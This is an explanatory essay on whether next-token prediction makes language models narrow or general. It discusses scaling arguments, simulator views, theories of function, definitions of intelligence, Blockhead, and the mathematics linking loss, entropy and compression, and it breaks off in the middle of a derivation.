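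A model could also lower its loss by memorising, and Gwern accepts that it will at first, because memorised pieces are quick to learn. A network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need. But the internet contains far more sums than that, so at some point the general method takes less space than memorising them. Gwern calls neural networks "lazy" because they learn the general method only when the data are too varied for shortcuts.

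Gwern had long found the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but unconvincing, because a model might need more text than exists, have to be impossibly large, or go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 removed much of this doubt because its loss kept falling as predicted and new abilities appeared as it fell. That is good evidence that the method hadn't yet reached its limit. But the figures in the table are a sketch of how learning might go, and Gwern acknowledges that nobody could say which abilities a given drop in loss would bring.

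### A passage, one token at a time

The following passage shows what the pretraining thesis has in mind.

*Paul put seven bottles of water in the freezer and went to bed. During the night three of them cracked, so Ingrid threw those away and carried the other four down to the cellar. In the morning Paul, who had heard nothing, went to look for his water in the freezer. "Quel dommage," said Ingrid, which is French for "what a pity".*

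Most of its tokens are easy. The table lists some that aren't, and two for comparison.

| Token | What would help to predict it | A cheaper way to guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Paul", at the start | Very little, since almost any name could come | None |
| "of", after "bottles" | English grammar | Counting which words follow "bottles" |
| "cracked" | Knowing that water expands as it freezes | "Bottles", "freezer" and "cracked" often occur together |
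| "four" | Subtracting three from seven | Small numbers are common after "the other" |
| "freezer", the second time | Working out that Paul doesn't know about the move | Repeating a place from earlier in the text |
| "pity" | Some French | "Quel dommage" often appears beside its translation |

The simpler guesses would do reasonably well on this passage alone, so a model could predict it well without any of the skills in the middle column. But those guesses fail when the details change. If Paul puts nine bottles in the freezer, the number becomes six. If Ingrid wakes him and tells him what she did, he goes to the cellar. A model that learned every such combination separately would need an enormous number of entries, while one that could subtract and keep track of what Paul knows would need two procedures. This is a reason to expect models to learn skills from varied data. We can test for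 those skills by changing the details and checking whether the predictions change correctly.

### The detective and the professor

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, popularized the argument with one example. In Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), he asks listeners to imagine the last page of a mystery novel, where the detective is about to name the culprit. A reader who has paid close attention can narrow the next word down to two or three names, or perhaps to one. Sutskever argues that a system that did this well must have understood something significant about the novel. He adds that understanding is hard to define, but anyone can measure how well a network guesses the next word, so researchers can improve its guesses and hope that understanding follows.

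He used the example again in an interview with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, the day after GPT-4 came out (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He thinks the example generalises because text is "a projection of the world", and a network has to learn some representation of whatever produced the text to compress its statistics really well.

The example shows that one token can depend on everything before it, but it is weaker evidence of what training produces. If there are ten suspects, a model that gives each a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 on the name, and one that has solved the case has a loss near zero. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, solving the case lowers the average loss by about 0.000023. A model might also name the right person because its training data included reviews of the book, or because culprits in such novels are often the people who seemed least suspicious.

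*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a student interviewing an old physics professor. The professor thinks silently before he answers, so the transcript records only the answer. To predict it, a model has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what he knows and how he will apply it. A model that can predict a new answer the first time it appears can't be relying on having memorised it, so it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

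The professor case is harder than the detective case because the professor's thinking isn't in the text. The inference is also sound, provided "predict" means getting the physics right and not just the style. But much of a long answer is ordinary English, so a model could reduce its loss a good deal by learning how professors talk. According to the same page, current models are also no longer trained only on prediction, so even a perfect version of the argument would explain only part of how they learned physics.

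### Predicting a writer and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, so a model trained on human text need not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. The predictor is given 8,633 first and has to find the factors. A computer can easily multiply two primes that are hundreds of digits long, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from their product.

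Predicting human text also involves predicting human mistakes. A child who forgets to carry may write that 27 plus 35 is 52. Predicting this answer well requires modeling both how addition works and how the child gets it wrong. Some text took people hours or days to write, but the model has to predict each token of it in a fixed number of steps. The results section of a scientific paper reports what researchers learned by running an experiment, so the model has to predict how the experiment came out.

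AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same asymmetry to argue against the idea that the smartest human authors set a ceiling on what a predictor can do. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever suggested that a good enough predictor could work out what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do. The loss doesn't measure this ability, though, because no such person wrote any of the text.

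Yudkowsky goes further and calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Several replies below his essay object that this compares a task with an ability. The difficulty of predicting text depends on how accurate the predictions must be, and ranges from easy to beyond anyone's ability. One commenter defends a more modest claim, that the task still leaves room for improvement after a model reaches human level, and adds that this is true of nearly all tasks, including chess.

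The modest reading, that predicting text has no human ceiling, is right, but it doesn't show that the task is broad, since Deep Blue's task had no human ceiling either and Deep Blue was narrow. The wider argument fails to show that a trained model has an ability just because that ability would lower its loss. Factoring large numbers is part of predicting the internet, for example, and Yudkowsky agrees that GPT won't learn to do it.

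### People at the same task

If predicting text differs from writing it, a system might be better than people at one and worse at the other. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even small language models, which write worse than people, predict the next token better. Players in the study read a web text and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million weights beat every player. Practice didn't help much, as the seven people who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

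Tokens are unfamiliar units for people, which may explain part of the gap. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, it shrank considerably. A second experiment compared perplexity. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so players saw two candidate tokens and said how likely each was to be the real one. If p(true) is the probability someone gives the true token, and each ratio says how many times as likely another token is, then

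p(true) = 1 / (1 + the sum of the ratios for all the other tokens)

so a sample of such ratios gives an estimate of p(true). By this estimate, people did worse than GPT-2's smallest version, which has 117 million weights. The method punishes people for being bad at giving probabilities, so the exact size of the gap means little.

GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including differences between them that don't affect coherence. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that writing text and predicting it are different tasks.

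Evidence that people predict text worse than GPT-2 also weakens one step in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and asked how anyone could deny that a model which reached it understood everything. At four characters per token, 0.7 bits per character is a perplexity of about 7, far better than any GPT-2 model achieved on web text. If people do predict worse than GPT-2, models passed the human level years ago while still making the mistakes that Marcus collected, so matching people's loss is poor evidence that a model matches their understanding.

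Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute much of the models' advantage over people at predicting text to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. A model is therefore more likely than a typical reader to know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. It can also retrieve a name from thousands of words earlier in a text, which readers of long Russian novels often can't do. Oh and Linzen report that since about 2022, models that are better at predicting text have been worse at explaining how long people take to read each word. Some of the improvement in loss therefore comes from remembering more than any person could, rather than from humanlike reasoning.

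### Simulating the writer

Web text has millions of authors who disagree with each other, and a model has to predict all of them. The essay *Simulators*, by a writer known as janus, describes a model trained on prediction as a simulator that, given an opening, can generate what might plausibly follow, including the people in it. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with an older idea of AI as an agent with a built-in goal. In janus's view, a helpful assistant or a villain in the text is a character that the model produces. The same model can produce a character who knows only about cooking and another who is a lawyer, so a single conversation may show only a small part of what the model can do.

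Andreas (2022) makes a more careful version of this claim in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argues that current models sometimes form a partial representation of an author's beliefs and goals when predicting a text, and that this representation affects what they write. He illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believe the statements on list A, a third believe those on list B, and a third believe those on both. Each article consists of ten statements by one author, and the articles aren't labeled by type of author.

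Knowing who is writing helps to predict the next statement. Suppose the lists are equally long and don't overlap. A type-A author is then twice as likely as a believer in everything to write any given statement from list A. After five such statements, the odds are 32 to 1 that the author is type A. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, and a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. If each statement is one token, that is about the best accuracy possible. When he set the network's starting state to the average for type-A articles, it produced type-A statements 89% of the time.

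Neither list of beliefs describes the network as a whole, and its articles contradict one another, but it can write consistently as one kind of author. This is relevant to the objection that a model trained on inconsistent text can't have anything like a writer's intent. However, real people's beliefs don't divide into two lists, and Andreas gives examples of GPT-3 contradicting itself within a few sentences. In one, a person never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet their mother always made it for them. He claims only that models sometimes, and partly, write as a consistent author.

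Yudkowsky rejects the words "simulator" and "imitator" for these models, because a model may predict people by methods quite unlike human thought, just as a person can predict how a flint will chip without becoming like a flint. The two sides differ less on breadth than they seem to, because a model that predicts a lawyer needs to work out what the lawyer would say about the case, whether it simulates the lawyer or uses some alien method.

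### What the argument assumes

Even if an ability would improve prediction, concluding that a trained model has it requires assumptions about the model, the text and the training.

The model must have enough capacity. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, about five times as many as the smallest model that Radford and colleagues tested. However many weights it has, the network must also be able to do the necessary work in the steps available before each token. It can sometimes spread that work over many tokens by writing out its reasoning. It can't do this when predicting the professor's transcript, because the next token is already part of the answer.

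The text must contain enough evidence of the activity. It has to be varied enough that memorising is harder than learning a procedure, and coherent enough that earlier parts of a document help predict later ones. An activity that people rarely write about will hardly affect the loss, however much skill it takes. The same is true of an activity whose results people record without the steps, unless the model can reconstruct the steps from other texts.

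The argument also requires training to find the procedure. The result about shared minima applies to a perfect predictor, which developers never get. Training improves predictions in small steps, and those steps are not guaranteed to lead from a good shortcut to a general method. Whether the argument holds for an imperfect predictor depends on which errors remain when training stops.

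## The view that the training task does not settle what a system is

Some people accept that pretraining scores a language model only on its predictions, but think a system scored that way could turn out either narrow or general. They reject an assumption that people on both sides of the debate often share, that the training task reveals what kind of system training produces. They disagree among themselves about whether the system's history, its behaviour or the processes inside it settle the matter instead.

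### A confusion of levels

Defenders of language models point out that developers also use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Sceptics reply that these are extra layers on a machine that still runs on prediction. Scott Alexander responds in his 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the sceptics take a fact about how a model learns and use it to describe what the model does afterwards. He adds that the same reasoning would make people predictors too.

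His argument relies on predictive coding, a theory of how the brain learns. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts the connections between neurons to do better next time. Someone who meets a tiger can predict the pounce and the roar only by knowing something about tigers, so a brain that learns to predict also learns about tigers. A child learns addition partly because only addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Alexander calls this an oversimplification, but basically true. His parallel has several levels:

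| Level | Person | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What shaped the learner | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | A company seeking profit |
| How it learns | Predicting the next sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| What the learning builds | Knowledge of the world and ordinary thinking, such as carrying the one | Probably something similar |
| How the hardware does it | Strange patterns of activity in neurons | Strange patterns of activity in the network |

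Alexander argues that a model shaped by next-token prediction need not work by calculating which token usually follows which. He compares it to a person doing a sum. Evolution selected for reproduction, but the person isn't trying to have children, and someone who learned arithmetic through prediction doesn't experience the sum as a prediction. Alexander cites research at Anthropic on how its model Claude determines where to break a line of text. This is literally a next-token task, but Claude does it by comparing internal measures of length, and the frequency with which line breaks follow the last token isn't enough to explain the result.

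The table's lower rows are factual claims about models, and the parallel can't establish them. If researchers examined a model's internals and found only a huge list of phrases, the model would be narrow, even though it would still be a mistake to confuse how it learned with what it does.

### Testing the comparison with evolution

The comparison with evolution does refute one inference, that a process which scores things on some result can produce only things that pursue that result. Human brains evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, yet some monks use theirs to keep a vow of celibacy.

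*Against LLM Reductionism* (2023) makes the same point by imagining breeders who keep a hundred thousand chimpanzees in isolation. The breeders ask each chimpanzee to guess the next word of texts from the internet, and breed only from the best 1%, for a trillion years. Early mutants do better by often choosing "the". Later ones complete "the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and much later ones may have something like inference, because it improves their guesses. The essay calls language models "next-token-prediction artefacts" rather than next-token predictors. It concedes that breeding differs from the way training adjusts weights, and leaves open whether such animals could use their abilities outside the task.

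Evolution selected both people and ticks for reproductive success, yet a tick does little besides wait, feed and breed. We can't tell from the objective alone which kind of organism to expect, so comparing language-model training to evolution is no better as evidence that language models are general than as evidence that they are narrow.

It also mixes up two rows of the table, which is why Alexander calls it "slightly off". Reproduction belongs in the top row and next-token prediction in the one below, so predictive coding is the proper counterpart of next-token prediction. That parallel is less secure, because neuroscientists haven't settled how much of the brain's learning predictive coding explains. People can also act on the world they are learning about, as when a child opens a door to see what is behind it, but a model in pretraining has no influence over the text it receives.

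Evolution and pretraining also differ in how much information they can store. A genome is too small to hold a language or a mother's face, so animals that could learn such things for themselves did better. Pretraining directly adjusts billions of weights, which can store many facts and phrases. The pressure towards general ways of learning is therefore weaker in a language model than it was in animals, but some remains because no model can store every text.

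"Reproduction machine" is a poor description of an accountant at work, because most of what people do isn't reproduction. "Next-token predictor" is a true description of a base model at work, because everything a language model outputs is a set of probabilities for the next token, but it is uninformative. Knowing that a telegraph operator sends only dots and dashes doesn't help anyone guess whether the operator speaks French.

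### Play-Doh, genes and pianos

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues that a language model does more than predict tokens. Someone could deny even that it predicts tokens, and say that it only multiplies numbers. The paper's reply is that training optimised the multiplication for predicting tokens, so the system does predict them. Developers then optimise the same system for answering questions and giving advice, so by the same reasoning it does those things too.

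They distinguish this kind of change from simply using a thing in a new way. Play-Doh started out as a wallpaper cleaner. When children began playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has changed the basic formula for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. On their view, a post-trained model is like Play-Doh because it has been modified for its new use.

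By this test, a base model used as a translator is like WD-40, and the critics are right to call it just a predictor. Alexander would disagree, because his argument doesn't depend on post-training.

In a second argument, which also covers base models, Grzankowski and colleagues compare the phrase "just next-token prediction" with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams introduced and Richard Dawkins popularized. On that view, natural selection works only on genes, and organisms are what genes build. Critics object that genes have to work together in a genome. A "selfish" stretch of DNA, for example, can spread by copying itself while damaging the genome that contains it. To explain this, a biologist has to follow selection on both the gene and the genome.

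The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, the units that get copied, from interactors, the units that interact with their environment and so determine which replicators get copied. For Grzankowski and colleagues, tokens are like replicators, and sentences and paragraphs are like interactors. Next-token prediction describes how a model assembles a paragraph, but it leaves out what the model has learned about what makes paragraphs coherent. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one system that learned to answer questions about baseball and another that learned to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction can't explain why only one of them can give baking advice.

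The example shows that "next-token predictor" is an incomplete explanation, but not that the systems do anything other than predict. A defender of the phrase can say that knowing how paragraphs work is part of predicting well. The comparison with genes is also inexact, because selection on organisms can work against selection on genes, but nothing in pretraining scores a paragraph separately from its tokens. Reinforcement learning, however, scores the whole attempt.

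Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, identify a more general mistake, the Redescription Fallacy, which is to argue that a system can't have an ability because its workings can be described more simply. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers hitting strings, and brains can think even though they are collections of firing neurons. The simpler description counts against an ability only if there is evidence that nothing fitting that description could have the ability.

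Some critics do offer such evidence. Bender and Koller argued that text lacks the information a learner would need to recover meaning. They may be wrong, but they don't commit the fallacy. Exposing the fallacy also doesn't show that a model has any particular ability, since a model without that ability could be trained on the same task. Millière and Buckner accept this. They think a model's architecture, objective, size and training data often don't determine what it can do, so researchers have to study its behaviour and internal workings.

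Lin focuses on the product built around the model. He agrees that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism, but argues that it misleads when treated as a complete account. The software around the model can add abilities. GeneGPT, for example, lets a language model query public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. A sceptic could fairly reply that much of this ability lies in the databases. Anyone who calls such a system general should therefore specify whether they mean the model alone or the model with its tools.

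Lin and Alexander both reject the slogan, but they describe models quite differently. Lin thinks models show functional understanding in bounded domains, meaning that they use information appropriately across tasks, but that they lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs and intentions. Alexander sees "good, normal thinking" in people and models alike.

### What a thing was selected for

So far, the objective looks like a poor guide to what a system is. But a well-developed family of theories in the philosophy of biology holds that a thing's function does come from its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces them to Larry Wright, who proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

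1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a result of X's being there.

Later versions by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander apply this to natural selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood left more descendants.

*A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson 2016) explains why many philosophers find the selected effects theory attractive. The theory separates functions from lucky accidents. A nose supports glasses and helps its owner breathe, but only breathing helps to explain why people have noses. The theory also makes sense of biologists' claim that zebras have stripes in order to deter biting flies, by treating it as an explanation of how the stripes came to exist. And it explains how things can malfunction. A broken arm still has its function, even though it can't perform it, because the function depends on the past. Garson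 argues that something can acquire a function without reproducing. A connection between neurons can acquire one if the brain keeps it, rather than another connection, because of what it does.

This reasoning extends easily to language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection and holds that a configuration of weights gets its function from how it helps reduce the loss. Garson limits his theory to biology, but Millikan's also covers tools. On this account, calling a base model a next-token predictor seems to state what it is for.

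The training objective matters because it determines what counts as a mistake. A base model is working properly if it predicts that a child who forgets to carry will write 52 for 27 plus 35, but a deployed assistant that gives a customer the same answer is malfunctioning. The objective also affects a network's internals. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) cites a finding that in some models, the internal representations of words crowd together because of the pretraining objective rather than the architecture.

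But the theory doesn't imply that the system is narrow. Natural selection favoured hearts because they contributed to survival and reproduction, but biologists give the heart the more specific function of pumping blood. By the same reasoning, if training kept part of a network because it did addition, and addition lowered the loss, then that part's function is to add. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make a similar distinction for whole models. They say a language model's proximate function is next-token prediction, but it may also have ultimate functions that it serves by predicting tokens. They are most confident about functions that come from human feedback, since raters reward answers for being true. More speculatively, they suggest that a model trained on records of a board game could acquire the function of predicting legal moves, because learning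 the rules is the most efficient way to reduce its errors. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) is more doubtful that pretraining gives a model any function concerning the world beyond the text.

A trait's evolutionary history is often consistent with more than one function. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their habitat are nearly always flies, so selection may have favoured detecting flies or detecting small, dark, moving things. Likewise, if a shortcut and a general method of addition give the same answers throughout the training text, the loss is the same for both. To find out which one a network uses, researchers have to test it on sums outside that text or examine its internals.

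A function is also different from an ability. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) mentions a standard objection to theories of this kind, that a creature with no evolutionary history would have no functions. Suppose a fault in a data centre set a network's weights to exactly those of a working chatbot. On these theories, the weights would have no function because nothing selected them, but the network would translate and write programs just as well as the original. Defenders of the theory can accept this because they are explaining what things are for, whereas a claim that language models are narrow is about what they can do.

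Some philosophers define a part's function without referring to its history. In Robert Cummins's rival account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole system, as a piston contributes to a car's ability to carry people. This account fits the accidental chatbot, but it loses the distinction between a part that malfunctions and a part that never had the function. Applying it also requires knowing what the whole system can do.

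### Judging by behaviour

The best-known formal definition of intelligence ignores history altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

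V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 0.125, 0.03125 and about 0.001. A specialist that gets full reward in the most complex environment and none elsewhere scores about 0.001, while a generalist that gets half the reward in all three scores 0.079, about eighty times as much. But a specialist in the simplest environment scores 0.125, higher than both. The formula therefore gives credit for breadth, but more credit for success in simple environments. Running a hospital would take a very long program to describe, so success at it would add almost nothing to the score.

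Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attention to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The definition is also hard to turn into a test because no program can calculate K(μ) for every environment, as Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

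The definition scores an agent on its behavior, not its training objective, so two agents that behave identically get the same score even if one learned from text and the other from playing games.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig judge real systems by their behaviour in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argue that the language models of that year had already achieved the most important parts of general intelligence. Earlier systems each did a task their builders had chosen in advance, while the new models could discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of task in many languages, and pick up new tasks from instructions or examples in a prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare them to ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, which was already a general-purpose machine even though later computers were vastly better. They would assess generality with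 a scorecard covering several dimensions rather than a yes or no.

This is a good case for breadth, and critics of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mostly dispute the models' proficiency instead. The models of 2023 made many mistakes, and a definition that also requires the proficiency of an educated adult would exclude them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can accept the mistakes and still call the models general, because a system can handle a wide range of tasks without doing them all well.

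### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, that behaves well for the wrong reason. As Millière and Buckner retell it, a "very large and clever team" with plenty of money and time works out a sensible reply to everything a person could say in a conversation of limited length. The machine stores all of these conversations. When someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. For each later remark, it finds a stored conversation that matches the whole exchange so far.

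Blockhead could discuss grief or physics as well as any person, but it only finds an entry and prints it. The intelligence in its replies belongs to the team that wrote them, and most philosophers agree that Blockhead itself isn't intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

Nobody could build Blockhead's lookup table. If a conversation had 1,000 places where a speaker could sensibly go on in just two ways, the table would need about 10^301 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Blockhead shows that different mechanisms can in principle produce the same behaviour, but the table's size limits the argument's force against real systems, because a machine of ordinary size that copes with a huge variety of new conversations can't be looking them all up.

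But a partial Blockhead is easier to build. Networks can memorise a lot of their training data, and a model that has seen an exam paper with its answers can pass the exam without knowing the subject. Millière and Buckner therefore argue that researchers should assume a model is retrieving stored answers, as Blockhead does, until they have evidence against it. They conclude that language models do more than retrieve answers, because models can blend patterns from their training text into new ones.

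Researchers who argue from a system's mechanisms must still decide which mechanisms count as general. A system that doesn't work like a lookup table can still be narrow. Deep Blue, for example, used search, which suits many games, but its move rules and its way of scoring positions applied only to chess.

### The cost of acquiring a skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that measures of skill miss the point. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a developer can buy skill at any task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks. His full definition uses the mathematics of program length, but it has roughly this form, averaged over tasks:

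intelligence ≈ skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts learning the task. Experience is what it gets while learning. The difficulty of generalising is how much the test situations differ from those the system has met. If two people start with the same relevant knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after three hands and the other after three thousand, the quicker learner scores higher.

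Under Chollet's definition, a system's intelligence depends on how it gets from what it had to what it can do, which involves its history, behaviour and internal workings. The training objective doesn't determine this, since a system could acquire skills efficiently or inefficiently under any objective. The definition uses behaviour to measure skill, but the two card players behave alike at the end and get different scores. Mechanism alone isn't enough either, because two systems might contain the same procedure for playing the game, though one was given it by its builder and the other worked it out.

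Language models are awkward to score this way because it isn't clear when the learning happens. If it happens during pretraining, the model's experience is trillions of tokens, which makes it a very inefficient learner. If it happens when the finished model reads a prompt, pretraining has supplied the prior knowledge and the experience is a few examples in the prompt. The model would then score well only on tasks for which pretraining gave little direct help. The score therefore depends heavily on whether a task is new to the model, which is hard to check because the training text is so large.

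### Four cases

The accounts can be compared by applying them to a look-up table, a chess engine, a deployed language model and a person.

| Case | Judged by what it was optimised for | Judged by behaviour | Judged by mechanism | Judged by Chollet's efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block's table | Broad: sensible replies to anything | General, up to the length of the stored conversations | Not general: it only looks things up | None: it learns nothing |
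| Chess engine | Narrow: winning at chess | Narrow | Narrow: search tied to the rules of chess | Little or none outside chess |
| Deployed language model | Disputed: predicting text, then giving answers that earn high scores | Broad but uneven | Depends on what is inside | Low if pretraining is the learning; otherwise it depends on the task |
| Person | Narrow: leaving descendants | General | General, as far as anyone can tell | High |

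A chess engine is narrow whether we judge it by its objective, its behaviour or its mechanism. Critics who compare language models to chess engines have therefore chosen a poor example for deciding which of these we should judge by.

Judging a system by its training objective gives the wrong answer for people. A defender could reasonably reply that evolution selected people's abilities to plan, talk and learn, which are broad. But this reply judges people by what evolution produced, so the defender must also judge a language model by what its training produced. Judging by the objective also makes Block's table look broad, because its designers wanted it to answer everything.

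Judged by behaviour alone, the imaginary table is in the same class as the person. Someone who only wants good answers may accept that, since the table gives them. On Legg and Hutter's measure, it would get credit for every reward its answers earned, though it would fail in any environment that ran past its last entry. On Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's scorecard, it would score highly for topics and languages. If "general" also means competent in unfamiliar tasks, the table is a misleading example, because it is designed so that it never meets anything unfamiliar. If some of its entries were removed, it would have no reply to those remarks, whereas a person can usually answer a remark they have never heard before.

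So behaviour and mechanism are less independent in systems that people can build than Block's story suggests. A language model that handles many tasks its training text didn't contain must have some procedure that works on new cases, although its behaviour may not show how far that procedure extends.

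## What low prediction error does and does not prove

People who call next-token prediction a general task argue that a model can't reach a very low loss without being able to do many other tasks. How low the loss has to be depends on the task and can be worked out mathematically.

### From one token to a whole text

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

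P(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token T | all earlier tokens)

The cautious model in the chocolate example gave "I really like chocolate" a probability of 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.04, or 0.0001. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so −ln P(text) is T times the loss. Here it is 4 × 2.303, or 9.21. So if computing power is no constraint, training a model to predict each token is the same as training it to give whole documents a high probability, as Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*.

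A system that outputs one token at a time can in principle capture structure longer than a token, contrary to one simple argument that next-token prediction is narrow. Any source of text, including a novelist who plans the ending first, has some probability of producing each token after the ones already on the page. A model with exactly those probabilities would write the same novels equally often. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) calls this the chain-rule defence. It shows that a suitable predictor exists, but not that a network of practical size could compute its probabilities or that training would find it.

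### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Suppose 80% of the children in a class answer 27 + 35 with 62, and the other 20% forget to carry and write 52. Three models predict the children's answers, and each answer is one token.

| Model | p(62) | p(52) | Loss | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the class | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
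| Confident in arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.929 | 0.429 |

The model that is best at arithmetic is the worst predictor. To see why this happens in general, write q for the true probability of each possible next token and p for the model's. The average loss is

−Σ q ln p = −Σ q ln q + Σ q ln(q/p)

The first term on the right is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. The second is the excess loss, −Σ q ln(p/q), also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since ln x is never more than x − 1, Σ q ln(p/q) is at most Σ (p − q), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The excess loss is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. So the only way to minimise the loss is to match the true probabilities after every beginning that occurs in the text, as Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state in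 *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*.

A perfect predictor would therefore make human mistakes as often as people make them, and in the same contexts. After a page from an arithmetic textbook, it would give nearly all its probability to the correct sum, 62, but after a page of a struggling child's homework, it might give 52 a higher probability. Someone who wants correct sums from it has to supply a beginning that correct sums usually follow. This matters for unfamiliar tasks, because the loss doesn't constrain what the model predicts after a beginning that never occurs in the text.

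Nobody knows the entropy of human writing, so a developer who measures a loss of 2.0 can't tell whether 0.01 or 0.5 of that is excess over the entropy. Subtracting two models' losses on the same text cancels the entropy and leaves the difference between their excesses. Developers can therefore tell which model is closer to perfect prediction, but not how close either one is.

### Prediction and compression

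Greene compressed news articles with a method called arithmetic coding, which turns any predictor into a compressor. The encoder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. "I" gets a stretch 0.1 wide. The encoder then divides that stretch among the possible second tokens, and so on. After "I really like chocolate", the stretch is 0.0001 wide, and the encoder stores a binary number that falls inside it. Narrower stretches take more binary digits to pinpoint, roughly −log2 of the width, or about 13 here. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the text.

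A compressor can also serve as a predictor if it gives each text a probability of 2^(−L), where L is the text's compressed length in bits. This works because a code has a limited number of short codewords, so a compressor that stores one text in few bits must use more bits for others. Excess loss is then the number of extra bits the compressor uses because its probabilities are wrong.

Because prediction and compression are equivalent, calling a language model a compressor is no evidence that it is general. But compression offers a fair way to deal with memorisation. A program that contained the whole text could "compress" it to almost nothing, so the count should include the program, which for a language model means its weights. Greene describes a method called prequential coding that avoids sending the weights. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks, and the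 sender encodes each passage before either network trains on it. The total compressed size is the sum of the losses over the whole of training. Memorising a passage doesn't help unless it comes up again. A low total therefore shows that the network learned regularities that carried over to later text, although these could be anything from spelling to physics.

### Common tasks and rare ones

Suppose the tokens that belong to some task make up a fraction f of all text, and call the average excess loss over all text ε. Then

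ε = f × (excess on the task) + (1 − f) × (excess on everything else)

The last term can't be negative, so

excess on the task ≤ ε / f

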